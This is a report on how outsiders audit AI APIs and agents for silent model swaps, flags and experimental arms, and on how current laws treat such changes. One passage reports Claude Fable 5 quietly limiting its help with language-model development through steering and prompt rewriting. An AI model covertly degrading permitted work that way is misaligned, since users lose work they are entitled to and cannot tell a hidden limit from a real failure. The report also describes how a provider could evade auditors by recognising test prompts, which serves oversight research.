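Many companies sell access to the same openly published models through an API, an interface for other programs. Customers cannot see whether a company's service for a given model, called an endpoint, runs the original model, a compressed version or something else. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to find out.

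The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, which can be the published model on the auditor's own computer or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The auditor then compares the answers position by position and counts how often they contain the same token (a word or part of one). If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble answers from the other as much as it resembles answers from its own source. The distance between the two sources is

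*D* = *s*(reference, reference) + *s*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *s*(reference, endpoint),

where *s* is the average similarity of two answers. Suppose reference answers match each other at 30% of positions, endpoint answers match each other at 34%, and answers from different sources match at 25%. Then *D* = 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.14. To judge whether 0.14 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance that large, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

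Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With these 250 answers per source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model or added a hidden watermark to its text. A harder version, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected a switch to a different model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it had about a 75% chance of detecting the switch.

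The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published models. Perplexity failed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and anyone can check the result with the published code.

A detected difference may be harmless. On a coding task, the measured distance between endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. An auditor who finds a difference would still have to run safety tests to learn whether it matters.

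### Silent model changes since 2025

Later methods make it cheap to monitor an endpoint continuously. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average log probabilities over time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

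Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to openly published models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers could not identify the causes because their method cannot distinguish a new model from a new type of chip.

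*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model normally chooses its most probable token. For a few prompts, the top two tokens are almost equally probable, and the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break this tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing.

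In a laboratory benchmark of small changes, their test scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and cost $2.20 a year. They then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one, according to the company's public changelog.

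Outsiders can now detect a lasting change in many plain endpoints for a few dollars a year or less. A provider that wants to avoid detection is much harder to catch. It could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It could also send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the hard case because most answers stay the same. The paper also warns that an audit can mistake an honest provider's undocumented choices of temperature, default prompt and server software for model substitution.

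*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often one audit raised an alarm after different changes, when the change affected every request.

| Change | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

The researchers designed the audit to catch fraud, so they count it as a success when the audit does not flag a small temperature change. Someone looking for hidden modes would also want to know about changed settings, since reasoning effort alone can greatly change an agent's performance.

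For agents, comparing actions may be more useful than comparing text. *AgentProv* (2026) presents the model behind an agent with situations where several tool calls are possible and compares how often it chooses each one. If a model runs a command immediately in 10% of cases one week and 30% the next, the auditor has detected a change and has some idea why it might be dangerous.

All these tests examine models behind an API, so they can miss changes to the finished product. Anthropic reported that the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect its API, so even hourly monitoring of the API would not have detected them. The tests are also hard to run on a product, because the harness adds its own instructions to each request and the user often cannot set the temperature.

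### Installed programs, release notes and telemetry

An agent that runs on a user's computer gives outsiders more to examine than a website does. They can search the program for flags, compare versions, and record the data it exchanges with the maker's servers, including telemetry (reports on how people use it).

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Installed program | Runtime flags and the code behind them | Features removed from that build, and changes made on the server |
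| Fetched flag values | This account's settings at this moment | Other accounts' values, unless the maker also sends the rules for assigning them |
| Telemetry | Events the program reports, sometimes including the user's arm | Why the maker runs the test, and anything it records only on its servers |
| Release notes | Changes the maker chose to announce | Unannounced changes, and who has a feature that is still rolling out |

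Flag names are often uninformative. According to *Claude Code's Secret Features*, the runtime flag for Agent Swarms is "tengu_amber_flint". Someone who found that name without the surrounding code would not know that the flag starts several agents. The Claude Code leak made the code much easier to read, but outsiders normally have only the compressed version.

Fetched flag values are the best of these sources because an outsider can read them directly, while a statistical test takes hundreds of requests. Volunteers could compare the values on their own computers to find which flags differ. The maker can easily prevent this by encrypting the values, or by evaluating the flags on its server and sending only the resulting instructions.

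User complaints are also evidence. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, users could describe the symptoms, but only the company could connect them to particular changes.

### The odds of meeting a rare arm

Suppose a maker assigns 1% of accounts to an experimental arm at random. The chance that *n* independent accounts all fall outside it is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 accounts this is 37%, so an auditor has a 63% chance of having at least one account in the arm. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 299 accounts, which would cost about $6,000 a month at $20 each.

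Outsiders who have an account in the arm must also detect that it is there. Suppose a test detects the arm 77% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary accounts. Among 299 accounts, about three would be in the arm, and the test would flag two of them along with 15 ordinary accounts. Testing those 17 accounts again would leave about two real cases and one false alarm.

This calculation assumes that every account has the same chance of being in the arm, which is often untrue. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in Bing took place in India, so an auditor with accounts only in other countries would not have found it. Suppose an arm contains 1% of a product's users, all in a country that has 5% of them. One in five users there is in the arm, so an auditor who guessed the right country would need only 14 accounts for a 95% chance of finding it, far fewer than if the arm were spread evenly across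 all users.

The same applies to subscription plans. An auditor with 299 accounts on the cheapest plan would not see a mode that only business customers have. No outside account would see a staff-only mode, such as Anthropic's message-queue experiment. Some firms also assign whole organisations to an arm so that colleagues have the same features. An institute with 100 accounts in one organisation would then have a 1% chance of seeing a 1% arm, instead of the 63% chance it would have if each account were assigned separately.

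A maker can also treat testers' accounts differently from other accounts. It might exclude new accounts from experiments because their users behave unusually, or exempt known researchers from limits that would interrupt their work. It could also do either to deceive auditors. Volunteers' ordinary, long-standing accounts are therefore better for an audit than accounts created for it, but they differ from each other in many ways, so the auditor needs more of them to distinguish an experiment from ordinary variation.

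### Research on people and agents in unknown arms

Hidden arms can distort the results of studies that aren't looking for them. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 attacks on each of two agents, using one account for each, and the attacks succeed 2% and 6% of the time. Chance would very rarely produce that gap. But if the second account is in an arm with a looser permission check, the two agents may be equally safe for most users. Running another 10,000 attacks from that account would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because they would all test the same arm.

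Studies of people using agents have similar problems. If a researcher gives an agent to 40 developers and the maker's hidden experiment gives four of them very short plans, those four are using a different product. Random assignment keeps this variation from favouring one group on average, but the variation still adds noise, and random assignment does not help if the maker changes the product for everyone halfway through. When another laboratory fails to reproduce the result, neither team can tell whether the first study was wrong or the two studies used different configurations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that undisclosed model substitution likewise invalidates benchmarks run through other companies' APIs.

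Anthropic initially placed an invisible limit on Claude Fable 5's help with developing language models, and this limit could affect people who study such models. According to the system card passage quoted in Ready's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the methods included rewriting prompts and using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity. Ready, who trains small models for a travel company, objected that a user who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect.

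Anthropic put the share of affected developers at 0.03%, according to Ready. A random panel of 299 developers would have included none of them 91% of the time. But a researcher testing the model's ability to do AI research might have triggered the limit in nearly every session. Comparing two identical accounts would not have revealed the limit, because it depended on the request and would have applied to both.

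Researchers knew to object because Anthropic had disclosed the limit in its system card, and Ready's post appeared on the day of the launch. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after critics called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic withdrew the invisible version within two days. Detecting the limit from answers alone would probably have taken much longer.

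Researchers can reduce the damage from hidden variation by spreading their tests over several accounts and repeating a fixed set of tasks at the start and end of a study. They should also record the date, program version, subscription plan, country and any flag values they can read. These precautions may reveal that a configuration changed, but they cannot recover the results the study would have produced without the change.

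### Detecting a mode or being told about it

Disclosure usually takes far less effort than outside testing and is more informative. One line in Together AI's changelog identified both the old and the new model, whereas the test by Chauvin and colleagues could show only that something had changed. The other seven changes they detected had no confirmed explanation. A maker can also disclose a mode that reaches 0.01% of accounts as easily as one that reaches half of them, while an auditor would need to test about 30,000 random accounts for a 95% chance of finding the rarer mode.

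Detection is still useful because a firm's statements can be wrong or incomplete, as Microsoft's first denial of the India test was. Even occasional audits give firms a reason to be accurate, since firms can't know which accounts belong to auditors.

Disclosure and outside testing also work well together. If a maker let users see their own configuration, an auditor could send the same tasks to two accounts with the same reported settings, instead of needing 299 accounts. A persistent difference between the accounts' responses would show that the reported settings were incomplete.

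## When the law treats a change as new

AI laws rarely require a company to disclose a hidden mode, though it could do so in one line of a changelog. Most require a new report or assessment only when a company releases a new model, substantially modifies an existing one, or changes a product in a category that lawmakers consider risky. A company can remove a confirmation step from a coding agent without meeting any of these conditions.

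Three invented changes help to compare the laws. Suppose a company has a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, and sells an agent that runs on it. It has already published a system card for the model. It then makes one of these changes:

- It adds one line to the agent's system prompt, telling it to finish jobs without stopping for confirmation.
- It switches on a background agent, which works while the user is away, for 1% of users.
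- It gives users in one country a new model that it has not released anywhere else.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information satisfies the requirement.

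AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full law, defines "frontier model" and "deploy" but not "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller developers do not have to write a framework, so readers may never learn how they decide. Anthropic has similarly proposed that developers update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

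Letting developers set the criterion has some merit. Legislators could not have listed every technique that makes a model more dangerous, and outsiders can criticise a published criterion. But two companies with different criteria could make the same change, and only one would have to produce a report.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It defines deployment as making the model available for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software". This wording separates the model from the surrounding software, so the added prompt line and the background agent probably don't count as modifications of the model. However, the law also describes an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", which could cover a whole agent. The narrower reading seems more natural because the threshold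 counts only the computation used in training.

The new model in one country is a clearer case because the definition of deployment has no minimum number of users and no geographic limit. Even a test like Microsoft's in India would need a report if the model exceeded the threshold. The law exempts making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it. Giving an outside safety laboratory access clearly fits this exemption. A company might argue that its A/B tests do too, although the customers in them are using the model for their own work.

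A large developer could also break the law indirectly by using a flag, because it must comply with its own framework. If it has committed in that framework to blocking requests about biological weapons with a classifier, turning the classifier off for 1% of users could be a violation even though the model is unchanged. However, the frameworks concern only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, and an agent that deletes one customer's database is far below that level.

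New York's rules are almost the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act to match them, including the undefined phrase "substantially modified". Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

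Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it when its information changes materially, but the contents listed in the law are mostly ownership, addresses and contacts. More importantly for hidden modes, New York's regulator can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it might be able to require reports on changes to an agent's permissions without a new law. The regulator has already opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

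Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). These audits take place even if the developer thinks nothing substantial has changed. But Anthropic's three harmful changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 each lasted between four days and five weeks, so an auditor would find a similar change only by examining records of past configurations.

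Another California law, AB 2013, has a trigger that fits products better. A developer must publish documentation about the training data before making a generative AI "system or service", or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, according to the legislative summary on CalMatters. The statute counts an update as substantial if it materially changes the product's functionality or performance. The background agent could meet that test, but the company would have to describe only its training data, which the flag did not change.

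### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed definition of a substantial modification, but the definition matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before releasing such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change.

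Switching on a single flag can meet this definition. Suppose a hiring tool has a flag that makes it give more weight to gaps in applicants' careers. This could bias the tool against parents or make it less accurate, and the Act has requirements on both. Switching the flag on would probably require a new assessment unless the provider had planned for it.

Providers can assess a planned change in advance. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition also excludes other foreseen changes. A provider could therefore list its flags, test the settings in the original assessment and switch between them later. This is a good way to encourage providers to tell assessors about switched-off features. But the definition does not specify how precise the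 plan must be. A sentence such as "the provider may add features remotely" should not be enough, because nobody can assess a feature from that description.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. The table takes its dates from the regulation and from *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

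| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Provisions under the general date | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
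| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus delays the duties without settling whether switching on an existing feature counts as a change to a system's design. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them until the provider makes a "significant change to the design". Suppose a provider releases a hiring tool in early 2027 with a switched-off feature and switches it on in 2028. The provider could argue that the design is the same because the code was there from the start. A regulator could answer that the tool now judges applicants differently.

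The Act also regulates testing high-risk systems on real people before release. The company must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration, and submit it to the national authority, according to SpringLex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, which reproduces the earlier text. Article 61 generally requires the participants' informed consent. The omnibus widened the range of regulated products that companies may test this way. A provision quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes other research before release from the Act.

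These rules would not have helped the Claude Code users with 40-line plans, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Article 60 also concerns tests before a system reaches the market, whereas an A/B test usually changes a product people already use. The Act does not directly address an experimental arm of a hiring tool that amounts to a substantial modification, but a regulator might treat it as a new system and require consent.

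One part of the Act depends on a product's configuration. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from releasing AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if they lack adequate safeguards and their design or "user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The omnibus's examples of safeguards include "safe prompt design and output controls, runtime prompt guardrails". A flag that turned off an image filter could therefore make a product illegal without any change to the model, though the Act does not specify whether changing a flag after release counts as a new release. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. No similar rule covers a change that lets an agent delete files without asking first.

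### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act separately regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do so. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

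Under that chapter, a company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report includes the system prompt and describes the versions in use. The company must update it if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include giving the model new tools, letting it use more computation when it answers, and materially changing how products use it. Of the rules on frontier models discussed here, this one comes closest to covering a harness.

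The background agent might require an update to the report, since it lets the model act without supervision and may give it new tools. It is unclear when that update would be due. If the update is needed because of a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish it before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, the company has a reasonable time to finish it. A company could therefore switch the agent on and update the report later, arguing that its flag changes the product and not the model. The added prompt line would require an update only if it undermined the case for accepting the risks, for instance by making the agent much more willing to attack other computers.

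Companies must also send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company could turn a flag on for three weeks and off again between two reports.

The omnibus made the AI Office responsible for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. One regulator can therefore supervise both Claude and Claude Code in the EU, which should make it easier to see how a change to one affects the other. But the Act contains few duties for the AI Office to enforce when an agent is not high-risk.

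### Platforms and consumer products

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, once a year and before they deploy "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. This duty depends on what the product does, whether or not it uses AI.

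The Commission relied on this duty in its case about TikTok Lite, a smaller version of TikTok's video app. TikTok launched the Lite version in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later.

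In August 2024 the Commission made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law, so the case does not establish exactly when a function becomes "critical". It does suggest that a company cannot avoid the duty by launching in only a few countries.

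On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. One question was whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them on the platform. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but the extension suggests the Commission thinks a platform may have to assess the risks when it replaces the model behind an existing function, even if the interface looks the same to users.

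The omnibus has since given the Commission powers under the AI Act over AI built into very large platforms, with the platform's own risk assessment as the starting point. The ban on intimate images now also applies, so a function like the one that caused the Grok scandal could break both laws. Claude Code is not an online platform, so neither the scandal nor the new powers affect it.

Consumer law covers more products. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) applies to services that a company supplies over time, such as subscriptions. If the company changes the service beyond what is necessary to keep it working as agreed, it must inform the consumer clearly, and the contract must give a valid reason for the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must usually give advance notice and let the consumer cancel.

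A home user in the EU who received the background agent would therefore have a good argument that the company had to tell them about it. But the directive does not require a safety test, and it does not protect people who buy an agent for work.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the newest federal-level commitments on AI safety are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

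Internal controls are a company's procedures for checking its own decisions, so the standards could easily cover feature flags. For example, they could require the safety team to approve any flag that loosens an agent's permissions, and the auditor could compare those approvals with the record of changes. If the standards require reviews only for new models, they will leave out the same changes as the state laws do.

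### The three changes under each rule

The table covers a large company that has signed the EU code and whose model exceeds the computing thresholds. The EU rules apply to the new model only if the country is in the EU.

| Rule | One added prompt line | Background agent for 1% of users | New model in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report, unless the release is mainly an evaluation |
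| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably no report | Probably no report | As in California, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model partly in New York |
| Illinois audits | Annual audit only | Annual audit only | Annual audit at least |
| California training-data law | Probably nothing | Possibly a new description of the training data | New description, if Californians can use the model |
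| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | New assessment if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes | Same test | Same test |
| EU AI Act, image bans | Illegal if it removes a necessary safeguard | Illegal if it can make such images and lacks safeguards | Same test |
| EU code of practice | Update only if the case for accepting the risks fails | Unclear, but an update is plausible | New report |
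| Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Probably nothing | Assessment first, if a critical impact is likely | Unclear whether a new model counts as a new function |
| Digital Content Directive, consumers only | Unclear | Notice to users | Notice to users |
| White House accord | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due |

None of these rules clearly requires a safety report on the line added to the coding agent in the invented case, even though that line would remove a check that protects users' files. A few lines of instructions were enough to cause Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, if xAI's account is right.

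The new model triggers the most duties, but small differences in the facts would remove many of them. If the company gave the country an older model that already had a system card, California and New York would not require another report. Users there might still be less safe than before, because the older model could be easier to attack or could work badly with the newer harness.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification do not exempt a change because it reaches only 1% of users. Under the Digital Services Act, a small share could make a critical impact less likely, though 1% of 45 million users is still 450,000 people.

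### Rules about models and rules about products

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the code of practice mainly cover models, while the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Digital Services Act cover products. A flag in a coding agent usually changes the product but not the model, so the rules on models do not clearly apply. The rules on products do not apply either, because a coding agent is normally neither high-risk nor a large platform.

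Lawmakers had sensible reasons for both limits. The computation used in training is much easier to measure than the danger of a prompt, and a short list of high-risk uses spares the makers of harmless products a lot of paperwork. If every flag needed a report, a company with 500 runtime flags would send regulators far more than they could read. Under these limits, though, a company may have to report a small improvement to a model's weights but can remove an agent's permission checks without telling anyone.

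A series of small changes can also avoid a rule that applies only to substantial ones. SB 53 does not state whether a developer should compare a modified model with the last version it reported on or with the version it is replacing. Suppose ten updates each raise the attack success rate by half a percentage point. No update looks substantial compared with the version before it, but the final rate is five points higher than the one in the system card.

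The card may then mislead readers. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither law specifies whether this includes a statement that was true when published but became false because of a later flag.

Companies have to publish little about a product's configuration. The transparency reports in California and New York do not have to mention tools, permissions or flags. The AI Act's technical documentation for high-risk systems and the code's model reports contain more detail, but companies give them to regulators, not the public. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) considered laws in the EU, California, Colorado and South Korea, and found that none prescribes a common record of the harness, or a common way to apply existing documentation duties when a company changes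 the harness but not the model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to follow or exceed the industry's best practices for disclosure.

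## What disclosure regulators could reasonably require

Most laws on frontier models do not require a company to report a change to an agent's permissions or instructions. Regulators of cars and medical devices have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because those products can also behave differently outside the test or change after approval. Their rules suggest three designs for a disclosure requirement, and a bill in the US Congress and a research proposal suggest two more. No single design would have exposed every known incident, so a regulator would need to combine them.

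### A list of every condition that changes behaviour

A car maker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each group of vehicles it wants to sell. Its application includes the results of standard emissions tests. Those tests cannot cover every speed, temperature and load, so the maker must also describe every "auxiliary emission control device" in the vehicle. The term covers any design element that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Such a device can be software alone, in which case it resembles a runtime flag, except that the car sets it from its own sensors.

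The maker must also justify each device, according to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen. A device that weakens emission controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless an exception applies, such as when the device protects the engine from damage. A car may therefore behave differently on the road and in the laboratory if the maker discloses the difference and has a good reason for it. In California, makers of heavy-duty engines describe the devices on a standard template every year for each engine family, according to the state's regulator, CARB.

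Volkswagen's cheating software recognised the driving pattern of the standard test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted nitrogen oxides at 35 times the US limit. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that the software, which came from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating. The company admitted that it deceived regulators and customers from about that time until November 2015. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, in addition to $1.5 billion in civil penalties and about $11 billion for car owners and environmental repair.

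The duty to list every emission control device did not expose Volkswagen's cheating, because the company concealed its defeat device. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by measuring emissions on the road.

The EPA then began its own wider testing in September 2015. It found at least eight undisclosed pieces of software in Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, according to an agency statement carried by Fleet Maintenance. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose the software, while still investigating whether any of it was a defeat device. The case covered about 100,000 Ram and Jeep vehicles and ended in a settlement in January 2019, according to the EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*.

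The Fiat Chrysler case is a good argument for adopting the same disclosure duty for AI agents, because the EPA could act on the missing disclosure without first proving what the software was for. An AI regulator would likewise find it much easier to show that a product contained an unlisted flag than to prove why the company added it.

The emissions rules also separate what the public may see from what the regulator keeps. EPA's *Class Determination 1-13*, which applies from the 2013 model year, makes all emission test results public. Device descriptions can stay confidential indefinitely if the maker shows that publication would seriously harm its competitive position. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (2008), test results remain public and device descriptions go through a confidentiality review. The EPA can also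 ask for a second copy of a document with the confidential parts removed.

An annual list would soon be out of date for an agent such as Claude Code. The maker would have to generate the list from the program and its flag service, and update it whenever a relevant value changed.

### A version identifier tied to approval

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and every vehicle sold must match the approved type. A software update after the sale can change a vehicle so that it no longer matches. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive updates.

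UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle makers to check whether each update makes the documents filed for approval wrong, means that earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle, or alters a function in a way that affects the approval. Makers must also record the update's purpose, the functions it could affect, whether they sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. Users must be able to learn what the update is for and what it will change.

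A vehicle can also carry an identifier, called an RXSWIN, for the software that matters to a particular approval. According to the software company itemis, the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions an identifier stands for. The identifier for the brakes would have to change after an update that affected their approval, but not after an update to the music player.

The maker of an agent could use one identifier for permissions and another for memory, and change each whenever a flag altered that part of the product. Two users with the same version of Claude Code but different permission checks would then see different permission identifiers. An evaluator could include the identifiers in its report so that customers could compare them with their own. The regulation's question about earlier test results, whether they still cover the product, is also the right one to ask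 about the results in a system card.

The weakness is that the maker decides which software an identifier covers. If a company left out the flags on its server, changing them could alter the agent's behaviour without changing the identifier. Car regulators are still working out the details too. When the vehicle does not store the identifiers, the maker must declare its software versions to the authority and update the declaration after every change. A paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes dropping the repeated declarations, because makers already declare versions for each regulation that an update affects. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed further amendments in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. AI regulators could avoid some of this trouble by asking for declarations only when a safety-relevant part changes.

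### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a poor fit for software that improves as its maker retrains it on new data, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can later make any change the plan covers without a new application.

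The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI describes a plan in which the maker lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it for a new type of scanner if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of images. The plan could not let the maker change the program to detect tumours instead, because the device has to keep its intended use.

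An agent's maker could use the same method for its flags. It might get approval to let the agent run between 5 and 20 commands before asking for confirmation, provided that each setting first passed 3,000 test runs without a destructive mistake. The maker would then only have to record a change to 15, but would need a new review to go to 40. It could change settings quickly within the approved range, and the evaluator would know that range in advance.

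The range has to cover combinations of flags, because safeguards often back each other up. For example, if a plan lets the maker turn off either confirmation prompts or the automatic reviewer, it should also state that at least one of the two must stay on.

Medical devices also have a narrow intended use, which makes it possible to choose a test and a pass mark. A coding agent may both edit a website and manage a company's servers, so passing one fixed set of tasks would be weaker evidence for an agent than for the stroke program. Public evidence does not yet show whether such plans have reduced harm from updates to medical devices.

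### Notice and review of experiments

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019. It would have required online services with more than 100 million monthly users to get informed consent before sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. The companies would also have had to tell users and the public about their experiments at least every 90 days, and set up an independent board with the power to approve, change or reject such research.

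The senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, and each version lapsed, so there is no record of how it would have worked. Its main precedent is in medical research, where independent boards review studies before anyone takes part. The bill would have imposed a similar duty on companies that treat experiments on users as ordinary product development.

For AI agents, the bill's definition is both too broad and too narrow. It covers the study of people's observable actions, which could include a test of where to put a button, but a company might argue that a test of two permission systems studies its software and not its users. The bill would also not have applied to a company that released an untested change to all users at once, since that isn't an experiment, and it could even have encouraged companies to do this.

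The 90-day report is the most useful part to keep. It would let a company finish a short experiment before describing it publicly. Reviewing experiments in advance would be worth the delay only for those that loosen an agent's safeguards. Reviewers would need to understand attacks on software as well as research ethics.

### A record of the harness

In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a common record for agents, which divides the harness into eight components. They included a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others, and could plausibly change the agent's abilities, safety or cost, or how easily others can audit it.

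| Component | What the record would describe |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task, uses helpers and decides when to stop |
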